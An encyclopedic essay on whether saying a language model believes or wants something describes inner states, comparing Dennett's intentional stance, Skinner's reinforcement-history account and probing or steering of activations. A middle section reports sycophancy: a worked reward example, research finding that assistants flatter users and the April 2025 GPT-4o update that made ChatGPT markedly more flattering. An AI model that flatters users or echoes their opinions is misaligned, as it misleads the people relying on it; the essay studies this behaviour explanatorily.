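# Whether attributing beliefs and wants to language models describes internal states

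## What it means to say that a language model believes or wants something

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people who use or study them often say that a model believes Paris is in France or wants to finish a task. A statement that a system believes, wants or intends something is called an ascription. People make ascriptions about one another, and about dogs and chess computers, but philosophers disagree about what such statements claim. An ascription might be a good way of predicting what the system will do, a summary of how training shaped it, or a report of a state inside it that helps to cause its behaviour. The choice matters in practice because, as Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), anyone judging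 whether an AI system is safe needs to know its goals and its picture of the world.

### Belief, desire and action

In the philosopher's sense, to believe something is to take it to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. What a person believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses and can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Most philosophers therefore class belief as a propositional attitude, a state that fits the pattern "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a sentence expressing the proposition. A person who hopes that it will rain and a person who fears that it will rain have different attitudes to the same proposition.

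Philosophers commonly divide attitudes into the belief-like and the desire-like, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the division by "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so someone who believes a shop is open when it is shut has made a mistake, while someone who merely wants it to be open has not. The difference could matter a great deal for a machine. Chalmers points out that a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, though the proposition is the same.

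Beliefs and desires together explain actions. Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, gives the example of Tom, who is on the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's, the department store, and believes it is uptown. The desire gives Tom a reason to board a bus, and the belief determines which one. Dennett adds the usually unstated premise that Tom is rational enough to put the two together. Given that premise, someone who knows what Tom wants and believes can also predict his choice of bus very reliably, though not infallibly.

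In a passage that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other. People desire an outcome when they are inclined to act in ways that would help produce it if their beliefs were true. They believe a proposition when they are inclined to act in ways that would help satisfy their desires if that proposition and their other beliefs were true. Because each definition depends on the other, a single act can't show what someone believes. A man who expects rain takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry and thinks umbrellas work. If he leaves it at home, he may expect sunshine or he may like getting wet. Similarly, different combinations of beliefs and desires could explain a model's answers.

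### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The weights come from training, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes as gradually adjusting them to optimise a "loss function", a measure of how well the network performs its task.

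The first task is to predict the next word. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. During training an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and nudges the weights so that this token would have scored higher. The text often runs to trillions of words. This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

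Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train it further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks grade the model's own outputs and the algorithm makes the well-graded kind more likely. The grades may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. The usual result is a persona, a character such as a helpful assistant, that the model produces in conversation.

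After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The user's message goes into the context, the network's input text, which can also include earlier turns and documents from the user. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer, drawing on the tokens that came before. It then computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) distinguishes these temporary states from the more permanent weights, which encode what the model has learned.

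Chalmers puts standing beliefs, the kind a person keeps while asleep, in the weights, and active judgements in the activations. That Paris is the capital of France would be a standing belief. But a model whose weights were fixed last year can learn only from its context that a bridge closed this morning. Two conversations with the same weights may therefore call for ascribing different beliefs, so it helps to speak of an instance, meaning a model together with the text now in its context. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers defends a similar view, that the user talks to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation rather than to the abstract model.

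Determining whether a language model has beliefs requires examining the trained model, not just knowing its training objective. Some sceptics argue that because developers train the system to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy". It leaves out the later stages of training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

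### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose a user pastes a traffic notice into a chat and asks for a route to the hospital across the river. According to the notice, the old bridge is closed. The model suggests a longer route by the motorway, and an onlooker says, "The model believes the bridge is closed."

On the predictive reading, attributing beliefs to a language model is justified if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well. Dennett calls this method the intentional stance. One assumes that the system is rational, works out what it should believe, want and do, and expects it to act accordingly. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the view behind this method, interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its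 behaviour well, and no particular neuron need correspond to any of them.

One can test the claim that a model believes a bridge is closed by asking it more questions. If it has that belief, it should allow for the detour when estimating how long an ambulance will take, and keep riders off the bridge when planning a cycle race. It should do the same when asked in German. The ascription is good if the answers are consistent with the belief and with each other, and poor if the model recommends the detour but two questions later estimates a driving time over the bridge. The experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) are behavioural tests of this kind.

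On the training-history reading, the onlooker's remark describes how past consequences shaped the system's behaviour. The idea comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who distrusted explanations based on inner beliefs and instead explained behaviour by a creature's reinforcement history, the record of which consequences followed which behaviours, and in what circumstances. On this reading, the remark means roughly that answers that fitted a notice in the context got better grades in training than answers that ignored it, and so this notice now keeps the model's routes off the bridge. Training records are evidence for or against that claim, but an experiment would provide stronger evidence. Developers could train a second copy without those grades. If the copy sends drivers over the bridge, the grades mattered, but if it behaves just like the first, the explanation is wrong about which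 part of the history mattered.

This reading fits reinforcement learning best. It fits pre-training less well, because in pre-training the algorithm corrects the network towards text that somebody else wrote, and it is debatable whether such a correction is a consequence in Skinner's sense.

On the inner-cause reading, the remark is true only if some state inside the system represents the bridge as closed and helps cause the behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind accept a similar view of people, in which a believer has a representation in the head with the right content, and that representation helps produce what the believer says and does.

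To look for such a state, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. A probe might well distinguish conversations about a closed bridge from conversations about an open one. This alone is weak evidence of such a state, because a model can contain information without using it. Dennett mentions a study of locusts whose nerves accurately encode wing position. When researchers blocked the signal and substituted random input, the locusts flew as well as before. Goldstein and Levinstein also worry that a powerful probe might compute the answer from other information in the activations, even though the model never computes it.

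Steering gives stronger evidence. Researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations damaged its ability to match verbs to their subjects, so the model had evidently been using that information. In the bridge case, researchers would leave the notice in the context, switch the supposed "closed" state to "open", and check whether the route now crosses the old bridge. If the route stays the same, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use, as in the locust.

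Even a successful intervention would not establish which attitude the model has toward what it represents. If the user had written "suppose the bridge were closed", the model would also have had to represent a closed bridge to plan around it, but that would be a supposition rather than a belief. Philosophers also disagree about how much inner structure a believer needs. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal for it, though perhaps not that it has attitudes in the ordinary sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Dretske held that bacteria that navigate by internal magnets lack full beliefs, but he thought the exact boundary was largely a matter of terminology.

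Claims about what a model wants are ambiguous in the same way. "The model wants the driver to arrive safely" may mean that one can predict its suggestions by assuming it has this aim, that safe routes got better grades in training, or that a state inside the model represents safe arrival as a goal and guides its choice of route.

None of this settles whether a language model is conscious, meaning whether it has any experiences. Lederman and Mahowald treat that question separately from whether it has beliefs and desires, and one can do so under any of the three readings.

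### Where the readings come apart

Often an ascription is true on all three readings, and the choice between them matters little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary case where it matters more. An alien called Rudolfo arrives on Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say he believes that a certain tax form is due on 15 April, and anyone who assumes this will predict his behaviour well. But nobody knows what is inside his head. He may have no internal representations of the right sort, or no real brain. If we discovered this, he would still count as having the belief on the predictive reading, but on the inner-cause reading he would never have believed anything about the form.

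In the bridge example, the model might have trained on text that nearly always sends hospital traffic by the motorway. It would then recommend the motorway whatever the notice contained. The onlooker would still predict its routes correctly, even though no state concerning a closure was producing them. Millière and Buckner warn that models can be right for the wrong reasons, and that experimenters need novel, carefully controlled questions to find out. Here, removing the notice and asking again would be enough. A defender of the predictive reading can fairly reply that the ascription was never a good one, since it predicted so little. That answers the motorway case, but Rudolfo passes every behavioural test, so the two readings still imply different answers about him.

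An inner state can also exist without showing in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Similarly, a model might have an internal state that represents the bridge as closed, but be fine-tuned to decline every question about traffic. An observer who saw only the refusals would have little reason to attribute that belief to the model.

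Models that behave identically can have different training histories. Two models might both keep drivers off the closed bridge, for example, though developers trained the first on written examples of an assistant heeding traffic notices and trained the second by giving its own answers poor grades whenever it ignored a notice. If their answers match on every question, the ascription is equally good for both on the predictive reading. On the training-history reading, it restates a different past for each model. On the inner-cause reading, one would have to examine the models' internal states, because matching answers do not guarantee matching states. Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, hold that what a state represents depends partly on its history, so two states could play the same causal role today and still differ in what they are for. If they are right, someone who holds the inner-cause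 reading will need the training records as well as the activations.

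## Skinner's pigeon and mental words as descriptions of past reinforcement

Skinner (1904–1990) was the most influential advocate of behaviourism, the programme of making psychology a science of behaviour. His plainest illustration of the training-history reading is a classroom demonstration with a pigeon, which he described in his 1963 essay "Behaviorism at Fifty" (reprinted in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, 1969).

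### Five sentences about a pigeon

The pigeon learned by operant conditioning, in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often an animal repeats it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example of a hungry rat in a box. If food arrives when the rat presses a lever while a light is on, the rat becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is hungry and the light comes on. The food is the reinforcement, and the light marks the occasion when pressing brings food. Skinner called this arrangement of occasion, behaviour and consequence a contingency of reinforcement.

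In the demonstration, a trainer gave a hungry pigeon food for movements that came closer and closer to a full clockwise turn, until the bird turned smoothly. Students then wrote down what they had seen, and Skinner restated the facts behind five of their statements.

| What the students wrote | Skinner's restatement |
|---|---|
| Conditioning made the pigeon expect reinforcement for the right behaviour | The pigeon got reinforcement when it behaved in a given way |
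| It walked around hoping that something would bring the food back | It walked around until the food container appeared again |
| It observed that a certain behaviour seemed to produce a result | A certain behaviour produced a result |
| It felt that it would get food because of its action | It got food when it acted in a given way |
| It came to associate its action with the click of the food dispenser | The click and the action were related in time |

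Each restatement drops a mental verb and keeps the outward events. A restatement can be true when the sentence it replaces is false, so it is not a translation in the ordinary sense. If food follows the pigeon's first movement to the right, the fourth restatement is already true of that movement, but the bird has not yet had a chance to learn that food will come. A behaviour can also produce a result that the pigeon fails to observe.

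Skinner accepted that the students' words "go beyond" the contingencies, since they also "identify effects on the pigeon". He objected that nobody had seen those effects. Everyone had seen the pigeon turn more often and more skilfully, but the students left that out. He thought they were describing what they themselves would have expected and hoped for in the pigeon's place.

### How people learn words for what only they can feel

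That diagnosis depends on a theory of how people learn to use such words about themselves, which Skinner had set out in *The operational analysis of psychological terms* (1945). Adults can teach a child the word "red" by approving when the child says it in front of red things. But an adult who teaches the word "toothache" has no contact with the child's tooth, as Skinner notes in *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* (B. F. Skinner Foundation).

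Skinner answered that the teacher needs only some public sign that usually accompanies the private event. He compared the case to a blind man who learns the names of objects by touch from a teacher who identifies them by sight. The lesson works because what the man feels and what the teacher sees occur together. Similarly, an adult who sees a child get hit by something can teach the child the word "hurts". With toothache, the adult relies on the child's other reactions, which in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract include a hand to the jaw, facial expressions and groans. People can also apply words for public things to private ones that resemble them. *On Psychological Terms That Appeal to the Mental* (Moore, 2001) gives the example of pain, which people learn to call sharp when a sharp object causes it and dull when a dull one does.

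All these methods are imprecise. Skinner pointed out that adults can't teach a child to tell diffidence from embarrassment as well as they can teach red from orange, because they can't check which feeling the child has. He concluded that people know their inner lives less well than they know the world around them. He also argued that Descartes could not start from the certainty that he was thinking, because he had to start as a baby and other people had to teach him to say "I think".

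This explains why the students found it easy to describe the pigeon's hopes. They had learned the word "hope" from people who could see only their outward signs, just as the students could see only the pigeon's, so such signs had always been enough to prompt the word. Skinner took this ease as "a sort of proof" that people rely heavily on public information even when they seem to describe something private.

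The proof is not enough to support the training-history reading. It shows what evidence people use when they ascribe hope, but the evidence for a claim can differ from what the claim means. Skinner himself describes adults as inferring a child's toothache from the groans, and the toothache they infer is an event in a tooth. A defender of the inner-cause reading can accept the whole account of teaching and still hold that "the pigeon expects food" is a guess about something inside the pigeon.

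### Mental way stations

Skinner called mental states such as anxiety and expectation "way stations", because psychologists place them between an event in the environment and the resulting behaviour. In one such explanation, a parent punishes a child, the child becomes anxious, and the anxiety affects how the child behaves as an adult. Skinner preferred to study directly how punishment changes behaviour, and he had three objections to ending the explanation at the anxiety.

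One of Skinner's objections to mental explanations was that they leave the causal account unfinished. Anxiety, for example, explains disturbed behaviour only when the anxiety itself has been explained. Skinner complained that psychoanalysts had reported thousands of thoughts that patients repressed because they were painful, but had rarely suggested why they were painful. An extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3* adds that telling someone to make an animal thirsty doesn't help them get it to drink unless they are also told how to make it thirsty. But Skinner allowed that a complete causal account could mention mental states as intermediate steps. His objection is therefore to incomplete explanations, and it gives no reason to doubt that the states exist.

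He also distrusted the evidence for them, which came largely from people's descriptions of themselves. Those descriptions use imprecise words, and people often don't know what has influenced them. The same caution applies to a language model's statements about itself. The model learned to write "I hope" from text by people describing their own lives, and no teacher could see whether anything similar was happening in the model. The objection is much weaker against a state that researchers find in the model's activations, because that evidence doesn't depend on the model's description of itself.

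The objection Skinner considered most serious was that people can observe their own behaviour only after it has begun, so what sounds like the report of a cause may be the report of an effect. Someone who says "I was hungrier than I thought" has probably just noticed how much they ate. Skinner suggested that when a psychotherapy patient recalls a repressed wish and gets better, the improvement could have come first and made the recall possible, though the therapist may credit the recall. The same problem arises when a model explains an answer after giving it, because the answer is already in its context when it writes the explanation. Activations are easier to place in time, since the network computes them before it produces the word they may help to cause.

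### What Skinner accepted inside the skin

Skinner did not deny inner events. He used the term "methodological behaviourists" for those who excluded such events from science because two observers could never agree about them. *About Behaviorism* (Skinner, 1974) illustrates their reasoning with a child who refuses a nutritious but unappetising food. If removing all other food makes the child hungry, and hunger makes the child eat, then removing the other food makes the child eat, and a psychologist can ignore the hunger.

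Skinner agreed that this approach had freed psychologists to study behaviour, but he thought leaving out private events was a mistake. He compared them to an effect in physics. A person who tosses a penny upwards also pushes the earth very slightly downwards, and physicists accept this although nobody can measure it. According to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extracts, he called his toothache "just as physical as my typewriter", though not public. He named his position radical behaviourism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts him as a methodological behaviourist, but it uses that term more broadly, for anyone who thinks psychology should study behaviour rather than an inner mind distinct from it.

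Skinner denied that inner events start anything. In *The Origins of Cognitive Thought* (1989), he compares a person to a clock. Looking inside a clock can explain why it keeps good time, but not why anyone wanted to keep time or how the clock came to have that design. He thought the corresponding answers for a person lie in evolution and in a history of reinforcement. He regarded the feelings people notice as mostly by-products of that history. He left it to brain science to explain how a stimulus leads to a response and how a consequence changes later behaviour. In his 1974 book, he even wrote that what an organism does will turn out to depend on "what it is, at the moment it behaves".

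This brings Skinner closer to the inner-cause reading than his reputation suggests. That reading requires a state that helps to cause behaviour, and training can produce such a state. The remaining disagreement is about content, because Skinner doubted that the states inside an animal represent anything. When a rat presses a lever more often after getting food, a cognitive psychologist may say that it has learned the rule that pressing produces food. Skinner replied that this rule is the experimenter's description of the apparatus. He held that reinforcement changes the rat, but saw no reason to suppose that the rat has stored a sentence about levers.

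Skinner also argued more generally against inner copies of the world. He imagined a coating on the visual part of the brain that could be developed like a photograph to show what the person was looking at. He said this would be a disaster for the science of vision, because someone would still have to explain how the person sees the picture. The argument works against a copy that needs a viewer, but it does not rule out an internal state that carries information about a lever and affects what the animal does next, since nothing has to look at such a state. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular animal or network has one.

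Skinner's view also differs from that of Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who treated many mental words as names for dispositions. For Ryle, calling a man vain means that he tends to behave in certain ways, much as calling a glass brittle means that it tends to break. According to Moore, Skinner agreed about belief, holding that how strongly someone believes a thing is the probability that they will act on it. But he took some other mental words to name events that happen at a particular time, such as feeling a pain or having a tune running through one's head.

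Skinner's followers also refuse to treat dispositions as causes. Ryle was willing to say that a glass broke when a stone hit it because it was brittle. Moore prefers to say that, given that the glass was brittle, it broke when the stone hit it, and to look for the cause of the brittleness in the glass's molecular structure or manufacturing. Similarly, he would explain a pigeon's pecking by how long it has gone without food, rather than treat "hunger" as the cause.

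### Whether mental words sum up a history

Skinner is often summarised as saying that mental words describe histories of reinforcement, but this fits only some of what he wrote. Most of the restatements of the pigeon sentences do describe the conditions under which the bird got food. Other passages treat a belief as a probability of acting, which is a present fact caused by that history. After a large meal, the pigeon may stop turning, and people would say that it no longer wants food, although its training history is the same. "Wants food" must therefore depend partly on the bird's present condition. Skinner recognised this when he related such states to deprivation and satiation as well as to schedules of reinforcement.

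Skinner also did not settle on whether to keep mental words. In his 1974 book, he wrote that some mental expressions can be "translated into behavior", while others should be "discarded as unnecessary or meaningless". By 1989 he was arguing that words for mental processes almost always began as words for behaviour or its setting. To want something originally meant to lack it, and "intention" comes from a Latin word for stretching. He was happy for psychologists to use these words in daily life, but "not in their science!" The etymology is weaker evidence than he made it seem. He admitted that a word's old meaning need not be its present one, and that a court does not weigh evidence in the way a grocer weighs potatoes, though he thought the two had something in common.

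Moore (2013), in *Mentalism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, sorts mental talk into five kinds: it may concern private events, physiology, dispositions, or relations between behaviour and circumstances, or it may be an explanatory fiction. "Attention", for example, can describe how much a feature of the surroundings controls what a person does. None of the five is a summary of past reinforcement, although reinforcement would help to explain several of them. The training-history reading is thus simpler and more uniform than Skinner's own view, because it treats every ascription as a description of past reinforcement, as he treated the sentences about the pigeon.

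### A model that gets rewards for agreeing

A small example of reinforcement learning shows how a restatement like Skinner's would work for a language model. Suppose a user says that a poem is brilliant and asks what the model thinks. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the model has only two possible replies, to agree or to disagree. It holds a score for each, a and d, and turns them into a probability:

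P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)).

Both scores start at 0, so each reply has a probability of 0.5. A grader gives agreement a reward of 1 and disagreement a reward of 0. The average reward is therefore 0.5. The algorithm uses this average as a baseline, so it favours only replies whose reward is above 0.5.

A policy-gradient algorithm is a common method for this kind of training. It lets the model reply, and then changes the scores in whatever direction makes a better-than-average reply more probable. If the model agrees, the change to a is

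step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 − P(agree)) = 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The score for disagreeing falls by the same amount. The scores are now 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of agreement is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. If the model agrees again and the baseline stays the same, the next step raises the probability to about 0.71. If the model had disagreed in the first round, the probability of agreement would also have risen to about 0.62, because a reward of 0 is below the baseline and the algorithm would have made disagreement less likely.

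After many such steps the model nearly always agrees, and an onlooker says that it wants approval. Someone following Skinner would say instead that graders rewarded agreement when users had stated an opinion, and that the model now usually agrees when a user states one. This explains the behaviour without mentioning a want, and nothing in the calculation represents one. The reward is also absent from the finished model. The algorithm used it to change the scores, and the model need not have any record of it, just as Skinner's rat need not have stored a rule about levers.

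The example is too small to show that a real model lacks such a want, because two scores can't also represent what the user would like to hear. In a real model, the same kind of step changes a very large number of weights. The model could earn the reward by working out what would please the user and writing that, or by repeating whatever opinion appears in the message. Models using either method would agree with the user about the poem, but they would probably respond differently to a user who praises the poem and asks for harsh criticism. Skinner's restatement fits both models, while "wants approval" suits the one that tracks what pleases people.

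Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy, and there is good evidence that training contributes to it. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. They also found that people choosing between pairs of replies, in data of the kind developers use for training, were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and the automatic graders trained on such choices sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one. The grading therefore sometimes rewarded sycophancy, which is the contingency Skinner would look for.

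But reward did not cause all of the sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues followed one model through reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased, but the model was already sycophantic at the start, so its earlier training on text and example replies must have contributed. This is a problem for the restatement about graders, which attributes the habit to rewards.

An incident at OpenAI in April 2025 shows how hard it can be to identify which part of training caused a behavior. The company released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT markedly more flattering, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Skinner wanted this kind of explanation because it identifies something that developers can change. The explanation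 is not conclusive, because the update included other changes that OpenAI thought might have contributed, and withdrawing it reversed them all together. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the model whose training differed only in the ratings reward.

### Where the comparison with conditioning strains

A pigeon has to turn before food can follow the turn, but in pre-training the text supplies the right word whatever the model would have written. Pre-training is closer to copying a demonstration than to reinforcement, because no behaviour of the model has had a consequence. Someone might still call it reinforcement because the calculations are similar to those in reinforcement learning. In the two-reply example, a step of pre-training towards "agree" would use the same formula, with reward minus baseline fixed at 1, and would raise the probability of that reply from 0.5 to about 0.73.

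An animal gradually stops making a conditioned response when food no longer follows it, which psychologists call extinction. A model's weights also stay fixed in ordinary use, unlike the animal's habits, so years of unrewarded agreement would not weaken its tendency to agree. A user who objects to flattery can still change the model's later replies in that conversation, but the complaint does so as new text in the context, which in Skinner's terms makes it more like the light above the rat's lever than the food.

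Hunger has no obvious counterpart in the model either. Food reinforces turning because the pigeon lacks food, and Skinner's account of wanting starts from such a lack. In the poem example, the reward works the same way however much approval the model has already received. Any restatement of "the model wants approval" therefore has to leave out present deprivation, which helped explain the pigeon's behavior.

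Skinner had considered a seemingly similar difficulty. The model that read a notice about a closed bridge had never received a reward for avoiding that bridge. People do something comparable when they follow directions to a city and arrive without a wrong turn. As David Palmer explains in his foreword to Skinner's 1969 book, Skinner called this rule-governed behaviour. Because other people have reinforced the listener for following instructions in general, a new instruction can produce new behaviour immediately. The same account would cover the bridge if training had rewarded the model for heeding notices. It does not explain how the model gets from the words of a notice to a suitable route, which is the subject of the inner-cause reading.

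### Whether language models vindicate Skinner on language

Skinner extended his theory to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), where he treated speaking as behaviour that listeners shape by how they respond. The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the book in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). Chomsky's view that people are born with much of what they need to learn a language dominated linguistics for decades. Fluent chatbots have reopened the dispute. In *Could B.F. Skinner—the archetypical behaviorist psychologist—have been right…or at least half-right?*, Gardner recalls that as a student he cheered Chomsky's attacks.

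*Do Large Language Models Vindicate Skinner's Approach to Language?* makes the strongest claim for Skinner, which is that chatbots demonstrate that language can be learned from experience and that reinforcement is crucial to learning it. The models do support the claim about experience, but the claim about reinforcement is doubtful, because a base model already writes grammatical and coherent text before any grader has rewarded a reply. Reinforcement learning makes the model a better assistant after it has already learned the language.

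Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that the models undermine almost every strong claim linguists have made for innate knowledge of language. But he also holds that they contain representations of the structure and meaning of sentences. Skinner tried to do without inner representations, so if Piantadosi is right, the models count against both Chomsky and Skinner.

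It is also unclear how much we can learn about children from the models. According to a blog post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), AI systems have traditionally learned from more language than some people might take in over a lifetime. Their success shows that a general learning method can acquire a language from enough text, but a child learns from far less and may need inborn help to do it.

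## Dennett's chess computer and belief as successful prediction

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) disagreed with Skinner's view that psychologists should stop saying that a pigeon expects food. He wanted to keep such sentences because they let people predict what an animal or a machine will do without knowing how it works, and he argued that Skinner's own predictions tacitly relied on them. His main example, from a 1971 essay that he reprinted in *Brainstorms*, was a computer that plays chess.

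### One chess move predicted three ways

Suppose a woman playing chess against a computer has left her queen where the computer's bishop can take it, though one of her pawns could then take the bishop. She wants to predict the computer's next move. Dennett describes three ways to do this, which he calls stances.

From the physical stance, she would measure the electrical state of every part of the machine and use the laws of physics to calculate what happens next until a move appears on the screen. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. The physical stance is more useful when something goes wrong. If someone has unplugged the computer, she can easily predict that it won't make a move.

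From the design stance, she would assume that the machine works as its designers intended, and work through its program. Suppose the program gives a queen nine points and a bishop three, and looks one reply ahead. Taking the queen and then losing the bishop gains six points. If no other move gains more than one, the computer will take the queen. She doesn't need to know about the chips, just as people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

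From the intentional stance, she can ignore the program too. She assumes that the computer knows where the pieces are, wants to win and will choose sensible moves to do so. Giving up a bishop for a queen is an excellent trade, so she expects to lose her queen.

The intentional stance is the quickest of the three but also the riskiest, because it assumes that the machine is well designed as well as working. If a programmer had mistyped the queen's value as 0.9, the program would score the trade as a loss and not take the queen. Anyone who had read the program could predict this blunder, but it would surprise the player. Dennett thought the risk was worth taking because the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

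### What a system ought to believe

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains the method. One decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, given its purpose and its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and wants.

To work out a system's beliefs, one starts with the truths that matter to it and that it could have learned from experience. People in a lecture room could easily learn the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but they usually don't, because it doesn't interest them. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will involve many true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a bar stool is right that he is in a bar and that there is a stool in front of him. To work out the system's desires, one starts with basics such as survival, food and comfort, then adds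 whatever the system believes will help it get them. A chess computer's basic desire is to checkmate the opponent.

Dennett also uses the word "ought" to avoid the circularity in Stalnaker's definitions, where belief depends on desire and desire on belief. He accepts that a single act can't settle what someone believes, but replies that people mostly have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances over the long run. For animals, he relies on natural selection to make this true. A language model didn't evolve by natural selection, so the assumption that it is rational needs other support, such as its record on questions with known answers.

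The resulting predictions are often rough. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, and someone using the intentional stance may not be able to tell which of these the opponent will choose. They also can't predict a stock trader's exact purchases, though if they know the trader, they may be confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

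### A definition that looks circular

Dennett turned this method into an account of what belief is. In the introduction to *Brainstorms*, he asks what two creatures have in common when both believe that snow is white. One possible answer is that their brains are in the same physical state. He finds this very unlikely, and points out that a sundial and a digital watch can both show ten o'clock without sharing any physical feature that makes them do so. Another possible answer is that they are running the same program and have reached the same point in it. That would allow a brain and a computer to share a belief, but he sees no reason to think that even two people, with their different natures and upbringings, have the same program. His own answer is a formula:

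x believes that p if and only if x can be predictively attributed the belief that p.

For Dennett, to believe that snow is white is to be something whose behaviour one could predict by ascribing that belief to it. He admits that this looks as empty as defining a horse as any animal to which the word "horse" truly applies. He defends it by comparison with Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a fixed table of states and rules. An engineer could build the same Turing machine out of silicon chips or cogs. The two devices need not have anything physical in common when they are in state 5. They are both in that state because one scheme of description fits them both and predicts what each will do next. Talk of state 5 is informative, although nobody has translated it into physics. Similarly, Dennett thinks the word "belief" can appear on both sides of his formula as long as there are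 rules for ascribing beliefs and the ascriptions predict behaviour.

The strength of this defence depends on how precise the rules are. A Turing machine's table specifies exactly which state comes next, but two careful observers may disagree about what a rational agent ought to believe. Dennett concedes that his concept is "woefully informal" compared with Turing's.

Dennett's formula requires that ascribing beliefs and desires to something provide predictions people did not already have. This excludes the lectern in a lecture hall. One could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but Dennett replies that everyone already knew it would do nothing, and chose the belief and desire to fit.

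### The program that wanted its queen out

The formula allows a system to have a belief that nobody could find written inside it. Dennett gives an example in "A Cure for the Common Code?", a chapter of *Brainstorms* about the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that believing something means having a sentence in an inner code that expresses it and plays the right part in one's thinking. The designer of a chess program had complained to Dennett about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program represented many things explicitly, but it contained no rule that meant anything like "get the queen out early".

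Such a habit could easily arise without a rule about the queen. For instance, a program might score each position by the number of squares its pieces attack. A queen can attack more squares than any other piece, so the program would tend to bring it out early.

The designer's remark was a good ascription on the predictive reading, but on the inner-cause reading it was true only if some state inside the program had the content the remark attributed to it. In the imagined program, a rule about attacked squares causes the early queen moves, and changing that rule would also change how the program moves its rooks and bishops. The training-history reading does not apply if a programmer wrote the rule by hand, because the rule then has no training history.

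The word "thinks" is more useful when combined with other beliefs and wants we attribute to the program, though one could object that it adds nothing here because "it tends to bring its queen out early" predicts the same moves. If we also say that the program wants to win and sees that an early queen move would lose the queen to a knight, we should expect it to hold the queen back in that game. The tendency alone gives no reason to expect this exception.

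### Why beliefs can't all be stored sentences

In another chapter of *Brainstorms*, "Brain Writing and Mind Reading", Dennett argues that people can't store each of their beliefs as a sentence in the brain, because the beliefs are endless and the brain has limited room. He believes, for example, that New York is not on the moon, that salt is not sugar and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant. He points out that his readers already believed that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to them.

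Dennett concludes that the brain must hold some of its information in a form other than sentences, even if it stores only a core of sentences and derives the rest when needed. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. To use such a core, the brain needs a mechanism that picks out the relevant sentences and works out what follows from them. If the information guiding that mechanism were also stored as sentences, a further mechanism would have to find them and draw conclusions from them, and so on without end.

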